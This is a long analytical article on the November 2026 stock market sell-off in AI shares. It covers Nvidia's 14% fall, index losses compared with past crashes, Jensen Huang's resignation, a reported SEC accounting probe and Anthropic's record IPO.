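AMD, Micron and Sandisk fell less than on 5 November, but Nvidia's fall was one and a half times as large as on that day. Nvidia also faced bad news specific to the company that Friday, including reports that the US Securities and Exchange Commission was examining its accounts. The Dow fell less than it had the day before, and much less than on 5 November. The afternoon selling was broad, but over the whole day the losses were more concentrated in AI shares than after the elections.

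### How much of the fall came from Nvidia

Nvidia fell 14.01% to close at $125.53. The one-day fall removed roughly $490 billion from its market value, based on the Thursday value of about $3.52 trillion given in *无差别离场，市场到底在怕什么？* (2026), a commentary from the Chinese investment site Gelonghui.

Nvidia's weight in the S&P 500 was roughly 6.5% on 13 November, when the company was worth $3.9 trillion. By Thursday it had lost almost 10% of that value and the index 5.1%, which brings the weight down to about 6.2% and puts its effect on Friday's index at:

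0.062 × 14.01% ≈ 0.87%

Nvidia alone therefore accounted for a little under a quarter of the S&P 500's 3.70% fall (about 0.87 percentage points, or 62 of the 265 index points lost). If Nvidia had closed unchanged and the other shares had fallen as they did, the index would have lost 2.8% and ended near 6,973, still below the correction threshold of about 7,035.

The same method gives a rougher estimate for the Nasdaq. At its June weight of 10.59%, Nvidia would account for about 1.5 percentage points of the 5.28% fall. The true figure was probably lower because Nvidia's weight had likely shrunk since June. By Thursday, its shares had dropped about 40% from their October high, while the Nasdaq had dropped only 13.5% from its record.

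These sums measure only Nvidia's direct effect. Bad news about the largest AI chipmaker can also lead investors to sell shares in its suppliers and customers. The sums count those losses under the other companies and cannot separate them from losses that would have happened anyway.

### Was money leaving only technology?

At 12:59 p.m., Lango wrote in a note, "Money is leaving tech, not the market." This was a fair description of prices at the time, though not of money flows, because every share that one investor sells is bought by another. It was wrong by the close, when ten of the S&P 500's 11 sectors ended lower and the Dow had lost almost 950 points.

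Counting sectors makes the losses look more evenly spread than they were, however. Technology made up 38.2% of the S&P 500 in mid-November, so the sector's 7.11% fall took about 2.7 percentage points off the index, nearly three quarters of the total decline. The other ten sectors fell by 1.6% on average, which took off about 1 point. Some of that loss was also related to AI, because Amazon, Alphabet and Meta are outside the official technology sector.

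An average loss of 1.6% is large for one day, and it followed losses on Thursday, when nine in ten stocks in the index fell. Bénédicte Lowe, a strategist at BNP Paribas, doubted that other shares could escape the sell-off for long. Lowe described investors as "panic selling", and Xinhua reported Lowe as saying that no market could withstand a full unwinding of the technology trade. Technology makes up well over a third of the S&P 500, and anyone who sells a fund that tracks the index also sells the other sectors.

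Chris Larkin, who heads trading at the broker E*Trade, also saw emotion at work but drew the opposite conclusion. He told Fortune that the economy and company profits were in good shape and that the fall appeared to be "highly sentiment driven". The rise in staples and telephone shares suggests that many investors were still choosing among companies, since in a rush for cash they would probably have sold Walmart as well.

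### Trump's threat to tax data centres abroad

On the same Friday, President Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres in other countries. Lichtenberg, citing CNBC, wrote that the threat added to the selling.

The threat mattered because building abroad is one way around the restrictions that investors had feared since the elections. If Texas stops issuing permits, a hyperscaler can put its next data centre in another country, and Nvidia still sells the chips. A tax would make building abroad more expensive, and companies that also faced delays at home might build less.

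There is little sign in share prices that this was a main cause of the fall. The hyperscalers would pay such a tax, yet Microsoft and Alphabet lost less than 3%, about as much as on 5 November, when nobody had proposed one. Amazon and Meta fell further than they had that day. Traders also had reason to doubt that the tax would come, because a new tax normally needs an act of Congress and Democrats were due to control both chambers from January.

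### Losses abroad and in other assets

Asian markets fell most where chipmakers make up the largest share. Taiwan's index, which depends heavily on TSMC, had its steepest weekly loss since 1997, according to figures that Lichtenberg cites. Seoul's market depends similarly on the memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix. Japan's market is more varied, and the Nikkei fell only 1.8% in the sell-off on 5 November. Its loss of about 5% on 20 November suggests that the selling had spread further. An index of Chinese companies listed in New York fell 3.37% on Friday and 9.13% over the week.

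IANS's *Nasdaq posts worst week since Covid-19 pandemic over AI-linked fears* (2026) reported that the MSCI World index, which covers large and medium-sized companies in developed countries, lost 3.4% on Friday. American companies make up roughly 70% of the index. If they fell about as much as the S&P 500, the other companies lost between 2% and 3% on average.

Cryptocurrencies also fell, with Bitcoin down 5.1% to $58,333 and Ether down 8% to $1,601. IANS also reported selling in metals and emerging markets, while investors bought government bonds and the currencies they consider safest. The yield on 10-year US government bonds dropped below 5% during the day.

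Gold, which many people buy as protection against falling shares, had lost 16% since the start of October by Friday evening in Beijing, before New York opened, according to a Gelonghui commentary. Silver had lost 33%, copper 15%, crude oil 13% and bitcoin 27%. The commentary's figures are not all reliable, because it puts the Nasdaq's fall over the previous month at more than 15%, when the index was only 13.5% below its 6 October record at Thursday's close.

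Gelonghui offers two explanations for such a general decline. Investors who have borrowed to buy shares may have to sell whatever they can to repay their lenders, and gold is easy to sell. Or higher interest rates make gold less attractive because it pays no interest. The second explanation fits October, when yields were rising towards their peak, better than Friday 20 November, when they fell. Oil had dropped on hopes of an end to the war with Iran, so neither explanation is needed there. Copper may have a separate explanation, since data centres and their power lines use a lot of it and a slower buildout would reduce demand.

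### How much value the world's markets lost

The most striking estimate of total losses came the day after the fall, in *Global stock markets lose nearly $9 trillion as AI selloff rattles investors* (2026) from Press TV, Iran's state-run English-language channel. The headline and summary don't give the estimate's source, the markets it covers or its start date, so the figure is useful only as an order of magnitude.

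A total like this is a change in market value. If a company has a billion shares and the price drops from $100 to $86, its value falls by $14 billion, even if only a small fraction of the shares were traded that day. The shareholders are poorer on paper, but nobody has received the $14 billion.

The S&P 500's value can help test which period the estimate could cover. Nvidia's $3.9 trillion was about 6.5% of the index on 13 November, which implies that all the companies in it were worth about $60 trillion. The week's fall of 8.61% therefore erased about $5.2 trillion. The loss since the start of the month was similar, because the index stood at almost the same level on 13 November as before the elections. That leaves nearly $4 trillion of the estimate for smaller American companies and the rest of the world, which is plausible given how heavily Asian markets fell that week.

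The $9 trillion global loss probably covers either the week or the month up to 20 November, not the whole period since the record of 6 October. By 20 November the S&P 500 had fallen 11.6% from its peak, a loss of more than $7 trillion. If the $9 trillion covered that whole period, less than $2 trillion would be left for all other markets, which is too little given the losses in Taiwan, Japan and South Korea.

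A few days later, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *'Doesn't answer the big questions'*, gave a smaller figure, putting the stock market $5 trillion below its peak. It measures the fall since October, after a strong rally on Monday 23 November had recovered part of the loss. It is compatible with both a loss of more than $7 trillion at Friday's close and Press TV's worldwide total.

Paper losses had already hurt confidence among large shareholders before the worst of the week. In the University of Michigan's November survey, whose interviews ended on 16 November, people with the largest shareholdings reported that their personal finances had worsened. Overall confidence rose slightly that month, from 48 to 51.5, as fewer Americans expected high inflation.

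## How large was the fall by historical standards?

Based on closing values, the week to 20 November was the Nasdaq's worst since March 2020, but only by three thousandths of a percentage point. Friday's fall was far from the index's worst. The decline from the October record was also smaller than the one in April 2025.

### Was it the worst week since March 2020 or since April 2025?

Reuters reported that the Nasdaq had its largest weekly drop since March 2020. Xinhua wrote that the Nasdaq, the S&P 500 and the Dow all had their worst week since the tariff sell-off of early April 2025. The reports conflict on whether the Nasdaq fell more than it did in that April week. The two weekly falls are so close that they are equal when rounded to two decimal places.

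MT Newswires' *US Equity Indexes Plunge This Week as China Retaliates Against US Tariffs* (2025) gives the Nasdaq's closes as 17,322.99 on 28 March 2025 and 15,587.79 on 4 April. Associated Press' *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 3/28/2025* (2025) has the same starting value. The two weekly losses are therefore:

April 2025: (17,322.99 − 15,587.79) ÷ 17,322.99 = 10.017%

November 2026: (25,136.27 − 22,617.73) ÷ 25,136.27 = 10.020%

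Reuters was right, but the two weeks would have tied if the Nasdaq had closed 0.7 points higher on 20 November. The week to 20 March 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, was clearly worse, with a loss of 12.6%. The index lost 19.1% in the week that began with the crash of 19 October 1987.

The same sums for the other indexes give different answers.

| Index | Week to 4 April 2025 | Week to 20 November 2026 | Worst week since |
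|---|---:|---:|---|
| Nasdaq | −10.017% | −10.020% | March 2020 |
| S&P 500 | −9.08% | −8.61% | April 2025 |
| Dow | −7.86% | −8.02% | March 2020 |

Xinhua's statement is therefore correct only for the S&P 500. Associated Press' *Nasdaq composite goes negative for the year* (2026) also reports that the week was the S&P 500's worst in more than 18 months. The narrower Nasdaq 100 lost 10.43% in what IANS reported was its worst week since March 2020.

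The Dow, which has few technology companies, lost slightly more in November 2026 than it did after the tariffs of April 2025. This is surprising because the tariffs threatened importers and manufacturers of every kind, while most reports blamed the November sell-off on AI. Most of the Dow's November loss came before Friday, on days when banks, retailers and health insurers also fell.

Calendar weeks also make the two episodes look more alike than they were. In 2025 the Nasdaq was up 1.6% for the week by Wednesday 2 April, then lost 11.4% in two days. It kept falling the following week, and by 8 April it had lost 13.3% in four trading days. It lost 7.7% in the worst four days of November 2026. The two weekly losses are similar only because a weekend split the steeper April 2025 fall.

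Another way to rank the week is by how steadily prices fell. *AI stocks suffer their worst beating in years* (Mark, 2026) cites a count by the research firm Bespoke Investment Group of weeks in which the S&P 500 fell every day and lost at least 1% on four of them. Bespoke found only five others since the Second World War: in 1962, 1974 and 1978, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and in October 2008. The week qualifies on closing values, since Wednesday's 0.23% was the only loss smaller than 1%. The count measures how persistent the selling was, not how far prices fell, so it excludes the week in April 2025 when the index lost more but rose on some days. By Friday the S&P 500 had fallen for seven trading days in a row, its longest losing run since February 2020.

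A week this bad was much rarer for chipmakers than for the market as a whole. The semiconductor index lost about 17%, its worst loss since the week after the 2001 attacks, Mark wrote. Nvidia lost 23%, its worst week since 2008, according to *Nasdaq 100 Briefly Slips Into a Bear Market* (Faisal, 2026). It was also Nvidia's seventh weekly loss in a row, the longest such run since 2008 according to Cailian Press.

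### How Friday compares with other bad days

The Nasdaq's point losses on 5 and 20 November were the two largest in its history, but this reflects the level of the index more than the severity of the falls. On 19 October 1987 the Nasdaq lost only 46.10 points, but it had started the day at 406.30, so its percentage loss was more than twice that of 20 November 2026.

| Date | Change | Points |
|---|---:|---:|
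| 16 March 2020 | −12.32% | −970.28 |
| 19 October 1987 | −11.35% | −46.10 |
| 14 April 2000 | −9.67% | −355.49 |
| 12 March 2020 | −9.43% | −750.25 |
| 3 April 2025 | −5.97% | −1,050.44 |
| 4 April 2025 | −5.82% | −962.82 |
| 5 November 2026 | −5.52% | −1,421.52 |
| 20 November 2026 | −5.28% | −1,261.47 |

A one-day fall as large as Friday's 5.28% is unusual for the Nasdaq. The index dates from 1971, and in 43 of its 56 calendar years it had no daily loss that large. Only three days since the spring of 2020 have been worse, two in April 2025 and one on 5 November 2026. Friday's fall is not among the index's 20 largest percentage losses, the smallest of which was 6.30% in March 2001.

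Falls this large tend to come in clusters, because the fears behind them last for days or weeks. The crash of 1987 included losses of 11.35%, 9.00% and 9.01% within eight days, and March 2020 had three losses of more than 7% in a similar span. A second fall of more than 5% within 15 days was therefore less remarkable than it would be if daily returns were independent.

For people who think AI shares are in a bubble, the most important comparison is with 2000, when the dot-com boom in internet shares ended. The Nasdaq fell by 7.06%, 2.46% and 9.67% on 12, 13 and 14 April that year, or 18.1% in total. In 2026 the index took more than six weeks to fall that far. The slower fall doesn't show whether AI shares were too expensive, since an overpriced market can also decline slowly.

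### How far the Nasdaq was from its record

At Friday's close the Nasdaq was 18.05% below its record of 6 October:

(27,599.79 − 22,617.73) ÷ 27,599.79 = 18.05%

The Nasdaq was also down 2.7% for the year, after being up about 19% at its peak. Cailian Press noted that all three main indexes had closed at their lowest since April. The Nasdaq had first closed above Friday's level on 19 September 2025, so an investor who bought that day had earned only dividends in the 14 months since. Someone who bought on 20 November 2025 was still 2.4% ahead.

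Undoing the week's loss would take a gain of 11.1% from Friday's lower close:

0.1002 ÷ (1 − 0.1002) = 0.111

After the fall, the Nasdaq needed to rise 22.0% to return to its October record. That would take about two years at a steady 10% a year, but markets seldom recover steadily, and the Nasdaq closed more than a quarter of the gap the following Monday.

### Why the Nasdaq seemed to enter a correction more than once

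The financial press gave three dates for "the Nasdaq's" correction. The earliest, 2 November, refers to the Nasdaq 100, a different index from the Nasdaq Composite. *Nasdaq Correction* (2026), a post by the economist Menzie Chinn on Econbrowser, quotes a Bloomberg report that the Nasdaq 100 had entered a correction that day. The Composite had closed 7.8% below its record on the previous trading day and 8.1% below it on the next.

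The Composite's correction threshold was 24,839.81, or 90% of its October record. The index closed below it on 5 November, when Almazora reported the correction, and again on 16 November after a rally. Cailian Press was referring to the second drop when it wrote on 20 November that the Nasdaq had entered a correction earlier in the week.

Both dates are defensible. Some analysts judge each day whether an index is in a correction, and by that definition the Nasdaq entered one twice. Others count a correction as a single decline that lasts until the index sets a new record. They would date this one from 5 November and include the following week's rally in it. The second definition suits historical counts better, because under the first, an index that repeatedly crosses the threshold over a month can record half a dozen corrections in one decline.

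### Was the Nasdaq 100 in a bear market?

The Nasdaq 100 closed on 20 November at 25,028.98, 20% below its early October record, according to APA's *US-Börsen tiefrot* (2026). Cailian Press wrote that the index had entered a bear market, but Mark wrote that it had closed just short of one. Faisal explained that the index fell more than 20% below its record on Friday before recovering slightly by the close.

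The disagreement is probably about where to start measuring. EconoTimes' *Nasdaq-100 Ends November Down More Than 4%, About 13% Below October Peak* (2026) puts the October peak at 31,361 but does not specify whether this was a closing value or an intraday high. Friday's close was 20.2% below 31,361, which would make the fall a bear market. But if the record close was below 31,286, the fall between closes was less than 20%.

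The Composite peaked at 27,722.75 during trading on 6 October, about 0.45% above that day's close. If 31,361 was the Nasdaq 100's peak during trading and the gap was similar, its record close was about 31,220, and Friday's close was 19.8% below that. This estimate fits Faisal's account, because a slightly lower price during the day would have taken the index's fall past 20%. By the usual definition, the Nasdaq 100 most likely entered a bear market during trading on Friday but did not close in one.

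The 20% threshold matters mainly for historical counts, which need a cutoff. No rule forces investors to sell when an index is down 20%, and a holder who has lost 19.8% is hardly better off than one who has lost 20.2%.

Another 2.4% fall would have put the Composite in a bear market, and it had lost more than that on Monday of that week alone. In April 2025 it did enter a bear market, closing 24% below its record at its lowest point.

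### How often corrections turn into bear markets

The S&P 500 entered a correction on 20 November. Chris Larkin of E*Trade tried to reassure investors that day, telling Fortune that "only five of the past 15 corrections" in the index from record highs since 1983 had become bear markets, as Lichtenberg reported.

It extends E*TRADE's *Correction realities* (2025), which covered 14 corrections, five of which became bear markets. A case begins when the S&P 500 first closes at least 10% below an all-time high, so E*TRADE left out the 10.3% fall between July and October 2023, which did not start from a record. The correction of 2025 is evidently the fifteenth case. According to LPL Financial's *S&P 500 Teetering on the Edge of a Bear Market*, the index closed 18.9% below its record in that decline, so the correction did not become a bear market.

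Lichtenberg pointed out that the study is less soothing than Larkin's summary of it. In six of the 14 cases the S&P 500 fell at least another 10% after entering the correction. (An index that loses 10% and then another 10% is down only 19%, so there can be more such cases than bear markets.) Three corrections ended on the day they began. For the other 11, E*TRADE reported these figures:

| After the first close in a correction | Smallest | Median | Largest |
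|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Further fall | 1.7% | 10.7% | 51.9% |
| Total fall from the record | 12.1% | 19.9% | 56.8% |
| Trading days to the lowest close | 11 | 38 | 622 |

Leaving out the one-day corrections makes the typical outcome look worse. With them included, the median further fall would be a little under 10%. That is still a substantial loss for someone who buys on the first day of a correction. A further 10% fall from 6,910.39 would have taken the S&P 500 to about 6,219, which is 20.4% below its October record and therefore in a bear market.

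The time taken to return to a record varied just as widely, from 28 trading days to 1,788, or more than seven years. The S&P 500 would have needed a new record before 4 January 2027 to beat the quickest recovery. The index had taken 33 trading days to fall from its record into the correction, about twice the 16 it took in 2025. E*TRADE ranked the 2025 decline as the fifth-fastest since 1983.

### What 15 cases can show

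Larkin's "only five" bear markets out of 15 corrections is a rate of one in three, but 15 cases are too few to estimate the risk precisely. If every correction had the same chance of becoming a bear market, independent of the others, a standard 95% confidence interval for that chance would run from about 15% to 58%.

The result also depends on defining a bear market as a fall of at least 20%. The S&P 500 came within a percentage point of that threshold in 1990 and 1998, and within 1.1 points in 2025. If the threshold were 18.5%, at least eight of the 15 corrections would count as bear markets, which would suggest that a correction is more likely than not to become one.

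Changing the rules for choosing cases moves the figure in the other direction. Charles Schwab's *Market Correction* counts 27 corrections since November 1974, of which six (22%) became bear markets. Schwab starts nine years earlier, measures from the most recent peak, whether or not it was a record, and includes a correction that was still under way when the page was written. Schwab notes that there is no universally accepted definition of a correction, so neither count is official.

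A larger problem is that the cases had little in common. In 1987 the S&P 500 fell 20% in one day, a fall that E*TRADE notes is ruled out by the trading halts introduced afterwards. In 2008 banks were failing, and in 2020 a pandemic closed much of the economy. Investors in November 2026 needed to know whether lenders would keep financing data centres and whether AI developers could pay their bills, and an average of such different events was almost no help with either question.

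Nor does the count cover the Nasdaq, which was much closer to a bear market than the S&P 500. The Nasdaq has had several since the 1980s, including these five:

| Record close | Fall to the lowest close | Next record close |
|---|---:|---|
| August 1987 | 36% | August 1989 |
| March 2000 | 78% | April 2015 |
| February 2020 | 30% | June 2020 |
| November 2021 | 36% | February 2024 |
| December 2024 | 24% | June 2025 |

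The declines that began in 1987 and 2021 were equally deep, and both times investors waited about two years for a new record. The decline of 2020 was almost as deep but took less than four months to reverse, because governments and central banks quickly spent and lent very large sums. The decline that began in 2000 took 15 years to reverse. Many internet companies of that time had little profit to support their share prices and ran out of money when investors stopped funding them.

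## Why did Nvidia's results and Anthropic's share sale not stop the fall?

Investors had hoped that two events in the week of 16 November would revive AI shares. On Tuesday, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue 6% higher than analysts had forecast. On Wednesday evening, Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, priced its IPO, the largest on record. But by Friday's close, Nvidia's shares had fallen 23% in a week, and Anthropic's had lost more than half of their first-day gain.

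Investors were mainly worried about how many data centres companies would build in 2027 and 2028, and who would pay for them. They could learn little about that from Nvidia's results or Anthropic's share sale. Nvidia also had its own troubles, which began the week before.

### Huang's resignation

On Thursday 12 November Nvidia announced that Jensen Huang had resigned as president, chief executive and director with immediate effect. The announcement gave no reason. Colette Kress, the finance chief since 2013, became interim chief executive and kept the finance job. Harvey Jones, a former head of the chip-design software company Synopsys, became the first chair in Nvidia's history.

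The reasons for Huang's resignation came from press reports. Nvidia's board had said the previous Sunday that it would investigate his relationship with a technology executive whom US officials reportedly believed to be a Chinese spy, according to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader*. The executive had worked for Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that US authorities have been investigating since 2024 over alleged shipments of Nvidia chips to China. Huang admitted he had been "unfaithful" in his marriage, according to Inquisitr's *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia names Colette Kress interim CEO* (2026). Kiplinger also reported an affair with a direct subordinate. But Wired's sources said the board objected above all to Huang's "lack of candor", according to Tangermann (2026), in *The Federal Government Is Investigating Nvidia for “Accounting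 Issues”*.

PBS News reported in December that Huang disputes that the Megaspeed executive was a Chinese asset. China has also denied it, and Megaspeed says the executive left in August 2025, according to *SEC examines Nvidia accounting as shares log longest slide since 2008* (Dina, 2026). Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November, but investors who sold on the 20th could not have known it would.

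Jensen Huang's departure could reduce Nvidia's value in at least two ways. Elon Musk wrote that many of the company's supply deals "were a handshake with Jensen, not a written contract", as Tangermann reported. If Musk was right, a successor might have to pay more for memory and manufacturing. The affair also drew attention to Nvidia chips reaching China, and the US government soon tightened its export rules.

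Nvidia's leadership crisis seems to have affected other companies too. On 13 November, Nvidia's shares lost 2%, while those of AMD, which had no such crisis, lost 8.8%. José Torres of Interactive Brokers thought investors feared tighter regulation of all chipmakers. Cullen Rogers of Wedbush Fund Advisers played down the effect on other companies, telling Kiplinger that whether Nvidia could manage without its founder was "a Nvidia question, not an AI question".

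Nvidia's shares opened 12% to 14% lower on the morning Huang resigned but were down only about 4% by midday. They then kept falling, and 20 November was their seventh losing day in a row, so the run began on the day he resigned. (Xinhua's closing report on 20 November counted six, but The Straits Times' *Wall Street ends sharply lower* (2026) had already counted six by Thursday.)

### Nvidia's results

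Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to 25 October, 103% more than a year earlier. Data centres brought in $107.6 billion, or 93% of revenue. Net income rose 105% to $65.3 billion. Reuters had reported the day before the results that analysts expected revenue of $109.10 billion and a 90.4% rise in earnings.

Nvidia forecast revenue of $130 billion for the next quarter, plus or minus 3%, which is 12% more than in the quarter just ended. But the next quarter is a week longer, so revenue per week would rise by only about 4%. Nvidia also expected its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, to shrink to between 71% and 72%. The extra week and the margin forecast both appear in secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of Nvidia's filing.

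| | Quarter to 25 October | Next quarter (middle of forecast) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Weeks | 13 | 14 |
| Revenue | $115.8bn | $130.0bn |
| Revenue per week | $8.9bn | $9.3bn |
| Gross margin | 74.8% | 71.5% |
| Gross profit per week | $6.7bn | $6.6bn |
| Operating expenses | $9.2bn | about $11.0bn |
| Operating profit per week | $6.0bn | $5.9bn |

Measured this way, revenue would grow by about 4%, after growing 20% in the previous quarter, and operating profit would shrink by about 2%. These figures are only a rough guide, because chip shipments vary from week to week and Nvidia may have forecast cautiously. Even so, an investor could read the report and still sell, because the figures suggest that Nvidia's profit, which has doubled in a year, may be about to level off.

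The lower margin may be temporary. Nvidia had just started shipping Vera Rubin, its newest system, and new products often cost more to make at first. Memory had also become much more expensive in 2026, which helped Micron but hurt its customers.

Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers also rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a quarter, according to secwatch.observer. At the forecast margin, Nvidia would spend about $37 billion on making its products in the next quarter, so the commitments would cover more than two and a half years of production at that rate. When parts are scarce, these commitments let Nvidia fill orders that a competitor may have to turn down. But if customers such as neoclouds delay their data centres and postpone orders, Nvidia may still have to pay for the memory it reserved.

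Nvidia's growth rates imply that customers other than the hyperscalers accounted for more than half of the increase in its data-centre revenue over the year. Sales to these customers, which include smaller AI clouds and industrial companies, almost tripled to $47.5 billion, while sales to hyperscalers reached $60.1 billion. The group includes CoreWeave and Nebius, AI clouds whose debts had worried investors since October, as well as companies with secure finances. Nvidia does not report sales to the two kinds of customer separately.

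Kress then told analysts on Tuesday's call that Nvidia would be far more selective about deals that help customers pay for chips. Reuters reported the remark, and Slashdot's *Nvidia's Accounting Practices Now Being Investigated by America's SEC* (2026) quotes it. This would reduce Nvidia's losses if a customer failed, but a neocloud that had counted on Nvidia's help would have to find another lender or buy fewer chips.

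China mattered less to these results than the headlines suggested. Nvidia's $130 billion forecast included no sales of data-centre processors to China, so the new export rule could not reduce it directly. The rule could only reduce hopes of selling there later, or affect chips that reached China through other countries.

Nvidia's shares were up 2.3% at 4:26 p.m. New York time, minutes after the results came out, according to Phillips (2026), in *Nvidia's First Report Without Jensen Huang*. This gain came before the remark about financing, because Kress's call with analysts began at 5 p.m. The shares fell on Wednesday. On Thursday they rose nearly 5% early on but closed 3.3% lower, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as Anthropic debut fails to lift AI trade* (2026).

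The results also covered a quarter that ended nine days before the elections and more than two weeks before Huang resigned, so strong sales did not rule out any of the worries investors had in November. Before the results came out, Cameron (2026) had noted in *Nvidia Braces for First Post-Huang Earnings* that they might not reflect the scandal at all.

### What was the regulator examining?

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices what listed American companies tell their investors. The Wall Street Journal reported on Tuesday 17 November that the SEC had opened a civil investigation of Nvidia. According to Dina, the newspaper said the SEC was examining whether Nvidia's disclosures had misled investors.

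On Friday, two people briefed on the matter told Reuters that SEC enforcement staff were examining potential accounting issues. The New York Times then confirmed the investigation through its own sources, one of whom said that it was at an early stage and might not lead to charges. The SEC declined to comment to Reuters, and Nvidia did not respond to either outlet. Reuters added that an investigation is not evidence of wrongdoing and that many end without action.

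Neither outlet could say which accounting issues were under review. Both mentioned a change in how Nvidia reports its sales by country. Until 2025 Nvidia sorted revenue by the customer's billing address. It then switched to the location of the customer's headquarters, which removed Singapore from the list of countries. Revenue billed there had risen 70% to $104 billion, almost half of Nvidia's total, according to a Financial Times report also published on Tuesday. The New York Times wrote that Nvidia made the switch after the newspaper's October 2025 report on Megaspeed.

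Suppose an American cloud company buys $1 billion of chips through its Singapore office and installs them in Malaysia. Nvidia would report the sale under Singapore using the old method and under the United States using the new one, and neither method would show Malaysia. Total revenue and profit are the same either way, so the change could not have made Nvidia look more profitable than it was. It did make it harder for investors to see how much business passed through Singapore, where Megaspeed is based.

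Reuters also mentioned investors' unease about circular financing, which could matter more for profits. If Nvidia invests $1 billion in a neocloud that spends the money on Nvidia's chips, Nvidia records a $1 billion sale and owns a stake in the neocloud. If the neocloud then fails, the stake becomes worthless, and Nvidia has in effect given the chips away. Accountants therefore have to judge whether such a payment is really revenue. The SEC's enforcement chief, David Woodcock, had told Reuters in October that the agency was checking whether AI companies gave investors a full picture of their risks, but Reuters did not report that the SEC was examining Nvidia's circular deals.

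An unclear table of countries might bring Nvidia a fine and some embarrassment, but an error in revenue would cast doubt on the results that were supposed to reassure investors on Tuesday. On Friday nobody outside the investigation knew which problem Nvidia had, if either.

### Can the accounting report explain Friday's 14% fall?

Nvidia's shares were already down more than 6% on Friday before Reuters reported an SEC probe, according to the Reuters text that Slashdot quotes. They were down about 13% afterwards. *Nvidia Stock Plunges 12% After Reuters Reports an SEC Probe* (Phillips, 2026) puts the price at $128.13 at about 3:11 p.m., 12.2% below Thursday's close. The shares ended the day at $125.53, down 14.01%.

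The report therefore accounts for at most the part of Nvidia's fall beyond the first 6%, or about 57% of the day's loss. That limit assumes Nvidia's shares would otherwise have held steady, which is unlikely because AMD lost a further 2.6% between 1:44 p.m. and the close, and the whole market fell during those hours. Other bad news about Nvidia came out around the same time, including reports about Huang's treatment of staff and the board's doubts about him.

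Comparing Nvidia with other chipmakers gives a second estimate. On 5 November Nvidia fell 9.3% while the semiconductor index fell 12%, and on the afternoon of 16 November Nvidia was down 4.2% and the index 4.6%. If Nvidia had fallen in the same proportions to the index on 20 November, when the index fell 10.73%, it would have lost between 8% and 10%. The remaining 4 to 6 percentage points of its fall are a reasonable estimate of the effect of all the news specific to Nvidia that day.

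The accounting report probably caused between a third and a half of Nvidia's fall, and little of the fall in the wider market. Even if it caused all of the 8 points that Nvidia lost after the first 6%, that would have taken only about half a percentage point off the S&P 500. Asian markets had closed with heavy losses many hours before the report. AMD, Broadcom and Micron fell between 12% and 14%, although nobody had reported an SEC investigation of their accounts.

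Investors had known about the investigation since Tuesday, but they reacted strongly on Friday because that day's report mentioned accounting for the first time. Ma (2026), in *Nvidia plunges 14% amid SEC probe*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, noted that the authorities' scrutiny of Nvidia had until then focused on export controls and national security. Export problems threaten some of a company's future sales, whereas accounting problems can make investors doubt the sales it has already reported. Many people were also looking for a reason to sell that Friday, and the same news might have moved the price less earlier in the week.

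### Anthropic's offering

Anthropic had first planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. Kiplinger cited a Bloomberg report that investors had ordered about six times as many shares as were on offer. Such figures exaggerate demand, because investors who expect to receive only part of their order ask for more than they want. But demand was strong enough for Anthropic to raise both the price and the number of shares in a week when most AI shares were falling.

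Anthropic set the price at $83 a share on the evening of Wednesday 18 November. The sale raised $81.34 billion and valued the company at $1.414 trillion, Lichtenberg reported. The amount raised works out to 980 million shares, almost 6% of the company. At the top of the original price range, the sale would have raised $64.4 billion.

The banks that ran the sale fully used their right to sell extra shares at the same price. This raised the total to about $93.5 billion, or 1.127 billion shares, according to *美股收盘：AI交易遭遇猛烈抛售* (2026), a closing report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Anthropic's total proceeds were about $119.5 billion, including some $26 billion from placements, which are sales to chosen investors outside the public offering.

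Trading began shortly before noon on Thursday.

| | Price | Compared with the $83 offer price |
|---|---:|---:|
| First trade, Thursday | $111.50 | +34.3% |
| Thursday's close | $97.17 | +17.1% |
| Friday's low | $83.05 | +0.1% |
| Friday's close | $88.91 | +7.1% |

Anthropic's market value briefly passed $2 trillion on Thursday, according to The Straits Times. Investors who bought at the first trade had lost 20% by Friday evening, a day and a half later, but those who received shares in the offering were still up 7%.

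A first-day gain of 17% is weaker evidence of enthusiasm than it looks. Banks usually price an IPO a little below what they think the market will pay, so that buyers make a profit and come back for the next one. The fall from $111.50 that afternoon may be a better sign of investors' mood, because by then anyone could buy or sell.

Friday's low was just above the offer price, more likely because other investors had placed orders near $83 than because the banks were buying. Those investors had perhaps asked for shares at that price and received too few. In many IPOs the banks at first sell more shares than the company has issued. If the price sinks to the offer price, they buy the extra shares back in the market, which supports it. Anthropic's banks had taken the extra shares from the company instead, so they probably had no need to buy any back.

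### Did the offering drain money from other shares?

Some investors thought that Anthropic's offering was a reason for other shares to fall. "That money is coming from somewhere," said Jed Ellerbroek, a portfolio manager at Argent Capital, in a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. He argued that investors were rearranging their portfolios to make room for Anthropic, and that Thursday's price movements therefore did not mean much.

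The argument is sound in principle. In ordinary trading, a buyer's money goes to another investor, who can use it to buy something else, but in an IPO it goes to the company. Investors as a group then have more shares and less cash, so they have less to spend on other shares until the company's spending brings the money back into circulation.

The effect should be largest on other AI shares. Suppose a $10 billion fund limits AI shares to 40% of its holdings and is already at that limit. To buy $200 million of Anthropic, it has to sell $200 million of Nvidia, AMD or similar shares, even if its managers like those companies as much as before. If many funds do this in the same week, AI shares may fall without any bad news about AI.

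The sums involved were small compared with the losses, however.

| | Value | $93.5 billion as a percentage |
|---|---:|---:|
| All companies in the S&P 500, 13 November | about $60 trillion | 0.16% |
| The 41 AI-related companies in Bianco's list | about $29 trillion | 0.3% |
| The S&P 500's loss in the week | about $5.2 trillion | 1.8% |
| Nvidia's loss in the week | about $0.9 trillion | 10% |

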